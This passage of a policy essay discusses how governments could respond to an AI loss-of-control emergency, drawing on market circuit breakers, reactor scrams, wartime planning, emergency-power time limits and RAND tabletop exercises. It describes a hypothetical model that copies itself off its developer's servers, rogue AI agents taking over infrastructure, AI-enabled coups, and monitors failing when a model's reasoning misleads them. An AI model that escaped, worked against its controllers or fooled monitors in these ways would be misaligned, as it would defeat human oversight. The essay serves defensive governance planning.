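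South Korea's stock market rules suggest that one way to live with an imperfect threshold is to keep the response short. If futures fall by 5% for a minute, a "sidecar" stops computer-driven program trading for five minutes (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). If the main index falls by 8% for more than a minute, trading halts fully for 20 minutes (Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026)). By 6 November, there had been ten full halts in 2026 (The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)). A country can tolerate that many brief halts, but a threshold that tripped as often would be unacceptable if the response were to shut down hospital software.

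### Emergency shutdown in a nuclear reactor

Nuclear reactors have an automatic shutdown known as a scram. When sensors detect that pressure, temperature or another measurement has left its safe range, the control system drives rods into the reactor core within seconds. The rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods up, so if the power fails, the rods drop and shut the reactor down.

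The scram does not end the emergency. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when the earthquake struck in March 2011, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then cut the power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down over the following days. People had to decide how to cool the reactors and whom to evacuate.

An automatic halt at the developer on Friday night would likewise leave officials with the escaped copy still to find.

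### Accidental and adversarial incidents

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that automatic breakers suit accidental losses of control much better than adversarial ones. In an accidental loss, several AI systems might interact faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a crash. Because none of them is resisting, cutting the connections should stop the trouble, and engineers can then investigate and reconnect them. In an adversarial loss, an AI system is working against the people trying to control it, so the response should escalate in deliberate steps. Someone authorises each step, which stays in force until checks show that it is safe to relax.

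The scheme sorts the measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** measures affect no more than a single data centre. Isolating one machine is an example, and the developer can often do it without outside help.
- **Class 1** measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down a cloud provider's machines across a region or cutting network connections.
- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity over a wide area, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

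Each class needs higher authority than the one before. Class 2 needs the highest political approval and extremely strong evidence. Gruetzemacher thinks breakers are generally unsuitable for this class because a false alarm would be so destructive.

The difficulty is that somebody has to identify the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the paper does not explain how to do this, and in the Friday case nobody knows whether the model copied itself or a thief took it. The sensible first step is therefore one that suits both possibilities, such as isolating the machines without wiping them or automatically reconnecting them. Some of the proposed national "breakers" are also powers for a regulator to order a shutdown, so a person would have to use them. In practice, most of the truly automatic measures would belong to Class 0.

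### The British War Book

Governments can prepare the larger measures in writing even if they don't automate them. Before the Second World War, Britain had a War Book that set out what each department should do as war approached. *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026) describes the departments' own manuals, which contained checklists, staff rosters and step-by-step directions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. The original plan had a precautionary stage and a war stage. After the Munich crisis of 1938, officials added a "threat of war" stage between them.

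The planners had assumed that anyone could operate the book when the time came. Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who had helped to prepare it since 1935, recalled that this theory "proved to be fallacious". Officials who had never seen the book could not simply activate it. Ministers also struggled, because they could not manage the measures without knowing how each depended on the others. An evacuation, for instance, needs trains that may already be due to carry troops.

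An AI version might contain a drafted order to isolate servers, a warning to hospitals, a message to a foreign government and a list of who may sign each one, including when ministers are out of reach. The sequence of steps would matter too. If officials restricted the hospitals' model before warning the hospitals, doctors would learn of the restriction only when the model stopped working. If they warned the public before isolating the servers, a thief would have time to move a stolen model.

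Rehearsal is the obvious remedy, and the market halts give a little evidence that it helps. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt of March 2020, and the MWCB Working Group thought that practice from the first three may have helped. US exchanges now have to take part in industry-wide tests of the circuit breakers. A secret AI plan would be harder to rehearse, because the engineers and hosting companies carrying it out would need to see their parts.

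Britain stopped maintaining its War Book in 2004, so few serving officials can have used one. The government is now writing a replacement and has promised to finish it by the end of 2026 (Allison, 2026, *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year*). The old book depended on legal powers that Parliament granted ten days before Britain entered the war. Without similar powers, a hosting company would not have to obey an order drafted in advance.

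### How often the alarm would be wrong

An automatic response is only as reliable as the alarm that triggers it, and even a good alarm is usually wrong when the event is rare. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If emergencies happen on one day in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

Over 100,000 days there would be 100 emergencies, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also give a false alarm on 1% of the other 99,900 days, which is 999 times. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

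95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

This means roughly four alarms a year, with a real one about every three years. If the emergency were ten times rarer, fewer than one in 100 alarms would be real.

On these numbers, a cheap response is still justified. If isolating some machines and pausing a developer's tests costs £1 million, acting on every alarm is worthwhile as long as this would prevent more than about £11.5 million of harm in a real emergency. A serious attack could easily do more harm than that. But if restricting the hospitals' model costs £200 million each time, each restriction would have to prevent about £2.3 billion of harm in a real emergency, and the country would pay about £800 million a year, mostly in response to false alarms.

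Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should use a class of measures once an incident's damage is roughly as great as the damage the measures would do. That is reasonable if they are sure the incident is real. By the same calculation, if an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real, the damage at stake would have to be more than eleven times the damage the measures would do.

Reactor designers reduce false alarms by installing several sensors and requiring at least two to agree. If two detectors like the one above made their mistakes independently, about 90% of their joint alarms would be real, although together they would miss almost 10% of emergencies, compared with 5% for one detector. Independence is hard to achieve. Two monitors that both relied on a model's written reasoning, as Anthropic's did, could both fail if that reasoning was misleading. An engineer who checks the server logs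 is probably a better second check than another copy of the first detector.

### Decisions that still need people

A developer can safely automate steps that cause little disruption, are easy to undo and affect only its own machines, such as pausing a test, isolating a server and saving the logs. It can also automate the call to the government. Staff may ignore an alarm after ten false ones, which is a good reason to make the pause automatic.

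People still have to decide whether to restrict a model that hospitals use, because a false alarm would do great harm and a rule written months earlier could not reflect which patients depended on the model that weekend. They also have to decide what to tell the public, because a warning drafted in advance can give practical advice but cannot explain what the model did.

People also need to decide when to restart. Stock trading can resume after 15 minutes even if nobody knows why prices fell, but if an engineer reconnects a machine without knowing why the model copied itself, it may happen again. Whether a restriction stays in place by default should depend on who the delay harms. The developer's tests can stay off until somebody shows that they are safe, but a restriction on the hospitals' model should have a deadline by which named people must confirm, narrow or lift it.

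Someone must also be free to depart from the plan. People drafting a rule have time to hear objections, but they cannot foresee every emergency, so an official who sees that the planned response doesn't fit needs a way to stop it. US exchanges must report to the SEC, with recommendations, within six months of any market-wide trading halt. An AI circuit breaker would need a review at least as prompt. That review would need to cover false alarms as well as real emergencies, because false alarms would provide most of the evidence about whether the threshold was right.

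## The case against concentrated emergency power, and time limits as a safeguard

In the invented example, fear of blame would probably lead officials to extend the restriction on the hospitals' model. Critics of emergency powers think many such powers persist in this way. A temporary measure can last for decades without anyone plotting to keep it, if each official who could end it has a reason to wait a little longer.

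### The critics' case

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wrote one of the best-known versions of this argument, *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He accepted that a government needs extra powers after a terrorist attack, if only to reassure a frightened public. But leaders gain from the emergency. A governing party can tell voters that this is no time to change leaders. Security services that have just failed to stop an attack want to shift the blame and strike back. They will make many mistakes in the first weeks, and the government has reason to keep them secret.

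An AI emergency would create similar temptations. Officials who had missed the warning signs could try to show that they were in control by restricting far more models than necessary. Ministers could threaten to shut down a company that had criticized them, and a developer could lobby to keep a rival's model switched off.

Democracies that declare emergencies seem to run a political risk. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if democracy eroded in 4% of ordinary years, for example, it would erode in 7% of years with an emergency.

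Some of the difference may come from countries that were already in trouble. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments are more likely during an economic crisis to declare an emergency over political turmoil.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI would make it much easier for a few people to take over a country, even an established democracy. Today even dictators depend on other people, as *AI-enabled coups* explains, because soldiers have to fight for them and civil servants have to carry out their orders. AI could weaken that check in three ways:

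- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then trust.
- A few people could keep for themselves the AI systems that are best at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

An emergency body could accidentally cause the last of these. If it restricts a powerful model to protect the public, the developer's leaders and perhaps some officials may still be able to use it. Their access would hardly matter over a weekend, but it would after two years. The National Security Agency's request to confine cryptography research to a small team raises the same problem, although the agency had a sensible reason for asking.

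Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems among several groups and having governments buy from several independent suppliers. This conflicts with containment, which usually means giving fewer people access to the model. A restriction order should therefore state who keeps access and until when.

OpenAI's employees forced their board to back down in November 2023 by threatening to leave. If AI agents did most of the company's work, fewer people would be able to make that threat.

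The report lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. Someone has to be able to stop a developer's leaders too, so the report does not make a simple case against emergency bodies.

### Four kinds of time limit

The Roman Republic had the strictest rules on emergency power. When the state was in danger, the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so neither had much reason to exaggerate the danger. The dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could renew the term. He had vast military and police powers but depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. By Ackerman's count, about ninety men held the office over three hundred years, and none stayed past his term.

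The time limit on dictators did not save the Roman Republic. Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, after more than a century of disuse, and took it without a fixed term. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them personally, a condition that Davidson and colleagues fear AI could recreate.

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws, before Parliament votes on them. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and both Houses can vote to end them early. Even with approval, they last no more than 30 days after ministers make them. If Parliament is on a long break, the Act requires it to return within five days.

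Suppose ministers made regulations on Saturday 9 January 2027 and presented them to Parliament on the Monday. The regulations would lapse at the end of Sunday 17 January unless Parliament approved them, in which case they could last until the end of 7 February. Ministers could then make new regulations and ask Parliament again, as often as they liked. When a Commons committee examined the bill, one speaker objected to this and wanted the government to seek a full Act of Parliament after the initial period, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25*.

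Ministers must also meet three conditions, known as the "triple lock". An emergency must be happening or about to happen, the measures must be necessary and urgent, and the regulations must be proportionate. Ministers have never used these powers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), because they usually rely on laws written for specific kinds of emergency. During Covid they mainly used a public health law that gave Parliament 28 days, rather than seven, to approve urgent rules. Strict limits in one law may therefore do little if ministers can use another law with looser limits.

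The Covid inquiry recommended considering the 2004 powers as a stopgap until Parliament can pass a specific law. They might serve the same purpose in an AI emergency that threatened hospitals or communications, although the government tells planners not to count on them. The current review asked the public whether the triple lock is still appropriate, and accepted responses until 4 October 2026. It should report in March 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

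American law is much looser. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, as Little recounts at History.com. Congress ended all four and passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president can still declare an emergency alone. It ends after a year unless the president renews it, and there is no limit on renewals.

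Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled this kind of power unconstitutional in 1983. A president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Ackerman wanted each renewal to be harder than the one before. The executive could act alone for a week, or up to two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, further two-month extensions would need majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

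The table applies this to an emergency that begins on Friday 8 January 2027, with a first extension of two months. It assumes all 650 members of the House of Commons vote.

| Vote due by | Share needed | Votes needed | Emergency then lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Simple majority | 326 | 15 March |
| 15 March | 60% | 390 | 15 May |
| 15 May | 70% | 455 | 15 July |
| 15 July, then every two months | 80% | 520 | 15 September, then two months at a time |

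Labour won 411 seats in the 2024 election. A government of that size could win the January and March votes alone and would need opposition support only from May.

Ackerman also closed a loophole that would let a government allow an emergency to lapse and then declare a new one the next day with a simple majority. Under his rule, the share of votes needed to declare a new emergency would fall back one step every two months.

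Needing opposition votes would give the government even more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. These committees would have complete and immediate access to documents and would report to the legislature before each vote.

This rule has a serious weakness when applied to loss of control of an AI system. Ackerman designed it for terrorist attacks, which he thought would frighten a country without threatening its existence. If the system were still out of control in July, 131 members of the Commons could end the government's power to contain it.

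### What happened when the time came to renew

The American time limit has rarely ended an emergency. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists at least 45 national emergencies in effect on 24 June 2026. Twenty-four had lasted more than ten years, including 12 that had lasted at least twenty. The oldest, concerning Iran, dates from November 1979. In September the president renewed the emergency over the 2001 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

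Renewal takes very little effort. In January 2026 the president continued two emergencies with a single notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border* (2026). The reason given in the 2024 notice for the post-2001 emergency, reproduced in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, was that the terrorist threat continued. The Brennan Center notes that one emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal was late. The president then renewed it as usual.

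A president can also declare a new emergency after an earlier one lapses. A 2020 emergency over the security of the electricity grid appears never to have been renewed, and the president declared a new one in August 2026 (The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026)).

These numbers overstate the problem in one respect. Most of the emergencies exist because American law requires the president to declare one before imposing certain sanctions on foreigners, so they are really ordinary foreign policy. But this is what Ackerman feared, since people stop noticing an emergency once it becomes normal. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, considers several of the powers potentially dangerous.

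Congress can sometimes end an emergency. It ended the Covid emergency in April 2023 with the president's signature. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him.

France's state of emergency lasted almost two years, even though the law required parliament's approval for it to continue beyond 12 days. President François Hollande declared it on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. It let the authorities search homes without a judge's warrant and confine suspects to their homes. Parliament extended it six times, for two to seven months each time.

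On 14 July 2016 Hollande said the state of emergency would end later that month. That night an attacker killed 86 people in Nice, and the National Assembly then extended the emergency again by 489 votes to 26. Those 489 votes were 85% of the whole chamber, so even Ackerman's highest threshold would not have stopped the extension. The emergency ended in November 2017, after parliament had made modified versions of several emergency powers permanent.

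The French votes also show that a supermajority rule must specify whether its threshold is a share of votes cast or of all members. In February 2016, 212 deputies voted for an extension and 31 against. The 212 were 87% of those voting for or against, but only 37% of the Assembly's 577 members.

Governments sometimes break the rules for declaring emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115 (about 13%) unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Unlawful declarations were also more common where a second chamber had to approve a state of emergency, perhaps because some governments skipped a vote they found inconvenient.

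Bjørnskov and Voigt also studied whether emergency powers save lives in natural disasters, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what powers it gained by doing so, such as suspending rights, seizing property or dissolving parliament. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people affected and for differences such as income, population and type of government.

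More people died in disasters where constitutions gave governments more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights seemed to matter most. The two economists suspect that governments misuse disasters for other purposes. But the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the additional deaths are hard to attribute to the use of those powers. Countries with such constitutions may differ in some way the comparison missed. The results do not support the idea that more power leads to a better response.

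### The defence of executive discretion

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think legal limits like these do little good. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argued that an emergency changes how much liberty a country should trade for security. They thought the executive was best placed to judge the trade because it has more information than courts or legislatures and can act quickly and in secret. They also doubted that emergency powers only ever grow, since many of America's wartime restrictions ended with the war.

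*The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that politics and public opinion restrain a modern president much more than statutes do. The 45 emergencies fit this view well, because the 1976 law was supposed to prevent them.

Vermeule replied to Ackerman in *Self-Defeating Proposals*. One difficulty for Ackerman is that politicians who panic as he expects may not pass his rule, or may not keep to it afterwards. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticized him from the other side in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusting the whole idea of setting the normal constitution aside in a crisis.

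The argument about speed is strong for the first few days, but all three modern designs let the executive act before a vote. The argument is weaker a week later, when officials have had time to write down what they know. Legislators may not understand a model's logs, but they can ask what the restriction has prevented and how it has harmed the hospitals.

The argument that politics restrains emergency power is less reassuring for AI than for terrorism. The public cannot restrain a decision it has not heard of, and the pause in cryptography research became known only through leaks. Political restraint also depends partly on officials and employees who can refuse to cooperate, and AI might replace these people.

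Legal limits do have some effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that constitutions influence when governments declare emergencies, and that they constrain even governments that took power in a military coup.

### Which AI orders can safely lapse

A restriction on the hospitals' model can lapse safely in most cases, because the developer may keep the model off after the order ends and officials can issue a new order if new evidence appears. The same is true of an order limiting how many people may use a model.

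Other orders should not lapse automatically. If a machine holding an escaped copy of an AI model is isolated, its owner could reconnect it as soon as the order ends. If an order against publishing stolen model weights or a new attack on encryption lapsed, the material could be published, and nobody could recall it. When these orders reach their deadline, a court or regulator should have to decide whether to extend them, and they should stay in force until it does. That decision would need its own short deadline, or the order could continue indefinitely because nobody acted. Ackerman wanted governments to compensate innocent people they had detained, and a hosting company whose machines sit idle for months has a similar claim.

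A time limit does not protect against actions that cannot be undone. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, anything officials did before emergency regulations lapsed remains valid. If officials wipe a server, the evidence on it is still gone when their power expires. Deleting a model's weights, warning the public and telling another government a secret are also irreversible.

Irreversible actions need a safeguard before they are taken. Officials can often choose a reversible alternative, as OpenAI did when it encrypted its research model instead of deleting it. When they cannot, more people should have to agree first, as two boards did before the bank rescues of March 2023.

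An engineer can restart a model after a shutdown, but a patient who missed urgent treatment during it may not recover. A shutdown order therefore needs a short time limit, even though the shutdown itself is easy to reverse.

### Who must renew, and what expires

The official who ordered a shutdown should not be able to renew it alone, because the American experience suggests that renewal then becomes a formality. Neither the developer nor its rivals should have that power either, since the developer has an interest in ending the shutdown and its rivals have an interest in prolonging it.

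One reasonable rule would combine the British and American-inspired designs. A shutdown would end after seven days unless the legislature voted by simple majority to extend it for 30 days. Later extensions would need 60% and then 70% of the votes cast, so that the government eventually needed support from its opponents. These higher thresholds would apply to shutdowns of models that the public uses, but not of machines holding an escaped copy, because a minority could otherwise force a dangerous release by blocking an extension.

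France's experience suggests that a vote may not be enough of a check when people are frightened. Before each vote, the government should have to present new evidence of the danger, estimate the harm the shutdown is causing, and state the conditions under which it would end. Ackerman's opposition-led committee could examine whatever had to stay secret.

The emergency body needs its own expiry date, separate from those of its orders. If an order outlasts the body, as could happen with COBR, there may be nobody responsible for lifting it. If all the orders expire with the body, machines isolated under them may be reconnected that same night.

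The body could last for 30 days, with no power to extend itself. Before it closed, it would transfer each remaining order, with its existing deadline, to a named department or regulator. If the danger returned, ministers could convene the body again, but only by making a new decision.

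## How crisis committees have performed in simulated AI emergencies

The AI incidents of 2026 were too mild to show whether an ordinary crisis committee would cope with a serious incident. The closest evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play committee members, hear about an invented crisis and discuss what they would do. RAND has published the most detailed results, from its "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

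### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how four groups handled the same crisis. RAND ran the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each group had two hours to discuss options from its imaginary staff and recommend to the president how to respond.

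In the first half, an expert briefed the players on a huge cyberattack against driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the machinery that runs water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

The second half was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they were trying to achieve.

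The groups differed a lot in experience.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people who had worked in government. Two-thirds of all the players were analysts from RAND, other think tanks or universities, and the report mentions nobody from an AI company.

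In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess would have been damaging.

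All four groups also worried about further attacks, and players said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. But in another set of cyber crisis games, described in a report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), players who doubted that a government was behind an attack responded more slowly and tentatively. Both results are plausible, because people may hesitate to retaliate against the wrong country but still hurry to prevent the next attack. A real committee could therefore start containing an attack before it knew who was responsible.

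The RAND players wanted to take several steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second half, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. At least some players in every group also wanted to develop more AI quickly for cyberdefence.

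Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that civilians could destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group settled the matter, though both agreed that the government needed a message ready. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications too.

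Smith and colleagues highlight three things that players wanted in place before a crisis: a way to analyse AI models and attacks quickly, infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a detailed response plan. The report does not score the groups' decisions or list their final recommendations to the president, so readers cannot tell whether the experienced officials in the fourth run chose better than the junior analysts in the third.

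### Other exercises in the RAND series

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which six groups faced a slower problem. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had already reached what it considered AGI, and asked the government for support.

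The players' advice largely followed their beliefs about AI. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. Two committees that had heard the same briefing could therefore give a president opposite advice.

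The largest published exercise, described by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), involved ten groups and 119 people. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus started a pandemic while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made it somewhat worse, and whether to restrict AI models or go after the people misusing them.

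Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which health agencies would want for any pandemic. This somewhat supports the case for existing crisis committees, at least when an AI emergency causes a familiar kind of harm.

### Three European cabinets

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played the members of a cabinet.

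In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone could download it, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, so Shamir and colleagues list agreeing on thresholds in advance as one of the priorities. This recommendation is more useful than a general call for better preparation, because a government can write thresholds before it hires any AI experts.

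Ministers in the exercise also had a conflict of interest, because acting against FlowGPT's developer would have meant admitting their own mistake and damaging a company they considered a national asset. A minister who had championed a developer would be a poor choice to chair the real committee.

Other exercises have produced less public evidence. AI company executives have been privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, as Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). In October 2026, Japan's finance minister announced that the G7 group of large economies would hold exercises on AI risks in finance, but officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

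### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The organisers sent them a background paper in advance. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

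The organisers built the scenarios around three uncertainties: how fast AI would improve, how well people could control it, and how many developers would be at the frontier. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five possible situations in 2030:

- AI has barely improved, but people can control it more reliably.
- AI is much more capable and mostly controllable, but society depends on it in ways that leave it vulnerable.
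- Two or more competing actors have controllable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- One actor has the only controllable superintelligence.
- Nobody can control one or more superintelligent systems.

The main finding was that governments should prepare for the whole range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend checks to prevent a chief executive, a political leader or a single country from using advanced AI to dominate others. They say governments should prevent the development of AGI or superintelligence until a "legitimate and qualified" process judges the risk tolerable.

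The workshop was a foresight exercise in which participants considered where AI might be in 2030. They did not have to act as a committee resolving an emergency under a deadline. The results can help officials choose which emergencies to rehearse, but they provide little evidence about who should be on the committee.

### What the players lacked

Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise had to wait a week for investigators to identify the culprit. After the real attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's own staff made the connection, which suggests that government investigators would often need the developer's help to identify a culprit.

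Technical advice was scarce in the European exercises too. The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT, so they depended on its developer's account of the risks. The American players wanted experts who could study a rogue model quickly, but they were unsure whether the government should employ them or borrow them from AI companies. Borrowing would be faster, but borrowed experts might have to judge their own employer's model.

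Officials also lacked a reliable way to communicate with the developer, and European governments knew only what the company chose to share. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and contracts as leverage to obtain more information. This could work with a company such as FlowGPT's developer, but a foreign company that receives no government money would have less reason to cooperate.

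The American players also wanted to shut down only the infected machines. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the robots might have been made abroad, in which case foreign manufacturers would have had to help. Players doubted that the government could coordinate such a shutdown and were unsure what mechanism it should use.

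A law could give officials the power to order the shutdown, but they would still need a list of machines and a working switch. Some players wanted physical switches, because an attacker might have compromised the software. Two groups also discussed the security and civil rights problems of putting government-ordered switches in so many products.

### How far the results carry over

Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes the aim of its games as "not prediction but preparedness". After running a war game once, CNAS called the results preliminary and recommended checking such results with more exercises and other kinds of analysis.

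Four runs are too few to show how often a typical committee would behave a certain way. All four Robot Insurgency groups called for international cooperation, but if only half of all possible groups would do so, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four did (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The one group that worried about its communications is even weaker evidence. If half of all groups would raise that concern, there would be a 25% chance that exactly one of four did.

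These calculations also assume that the groups reached their views independently, but all four heard nearly the same briefing. Every group discussed a shutdown of digital systems, which is unsurprising because RAND's scenario already had the government considering one.

RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in the scenario, and players could respond only to the crisis they were given. A scenario built around a false alarm might have made them more worried about shutting down too much. Some of the centre's money came from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have also funded other work on catastrophic AI risks, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

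The choice of players could also matter. RAND invited people with relevant jobs or an interest in AI, some of them recommended by its own experts, whereas a real committee would include whoever held office at the time. The large number of analysts may be less of a problem than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results and found that political elites and ordinary people usually responded in similar ways. But those experiments did not reproduce a crisis meeting, where experience of government might matter more.

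Someone who switches off a hospital's software in an exercise harms no patients and faces no inquiry, which may make drastic options more attractive. With 11 to 14 people sharing two hours, each player also had only roughly ten minutes to speak, and briefings reduced that further. Such a short game cannot show how a committee would perform on its third night with little sleep.

Research on whether role-playing can predict real decisions is more encouraging. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Kesten Green tested several forecasting methods on six real conflicts. People who acted out the conflicts predicted the actual decision 64% of the time, compared with 28% for people who gave their opinion and 37% for experts in game theory. But Green's role-players represented opposing sides and reacted to each other, whereas everyone in Robot Insurgency sat on the same committee,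 and nobody played the Chinese government or a developer with a reason to withhold information.

Even an accurate exercise may not change what a government does. In September 1964, senior American officials played a war game, SIGMA II, in which bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. The United States began sustained bombing the following March, but North Vietnam did not give in.

Emergency planners in other fields have had trouble measuring the value of exercises. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, American public health agencies held many more exercises. RAND's *Bioterrorism Preparedness Training and Assessment Exercises for Local Public Health Agencies* found that little evidence supported these exercises, that many were poor because nobody had tested them enough, and that few gave agencies a way to assess their own performance.

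RAND's plans for Robot Insurgency could produce better evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or asking them to criticise a ready-made response plan. RAND could measure whether these changes help by assigning them to groups at random and having independent judges mark each group's recommendation. It could test in the same way whether having a developer's engineer on the line helps. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that hundreds of games have already been run, so RAND should be able to find enough players.

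## Who should sit: size, rank and technical experts

RAND put 11 to 14 players in each of its Robot Insurgency committees, so nobody had long to speak. Governments in real wars have used some groups of about that size and some less than half as large.

| Body | Members | Others who attended when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill's War Cabinet, late May 1940 | 5 | Armed services ministers, chiefs of staff, the Liberal leader |
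| ExComm, October 1962 | 13, including Kennedy | Diplomats, defence officials, retired statesmen |
| Falklands War Cabinet, April to June 1982 | 5 | Chief of the Defence Staff, attorney general, senior civil servants |

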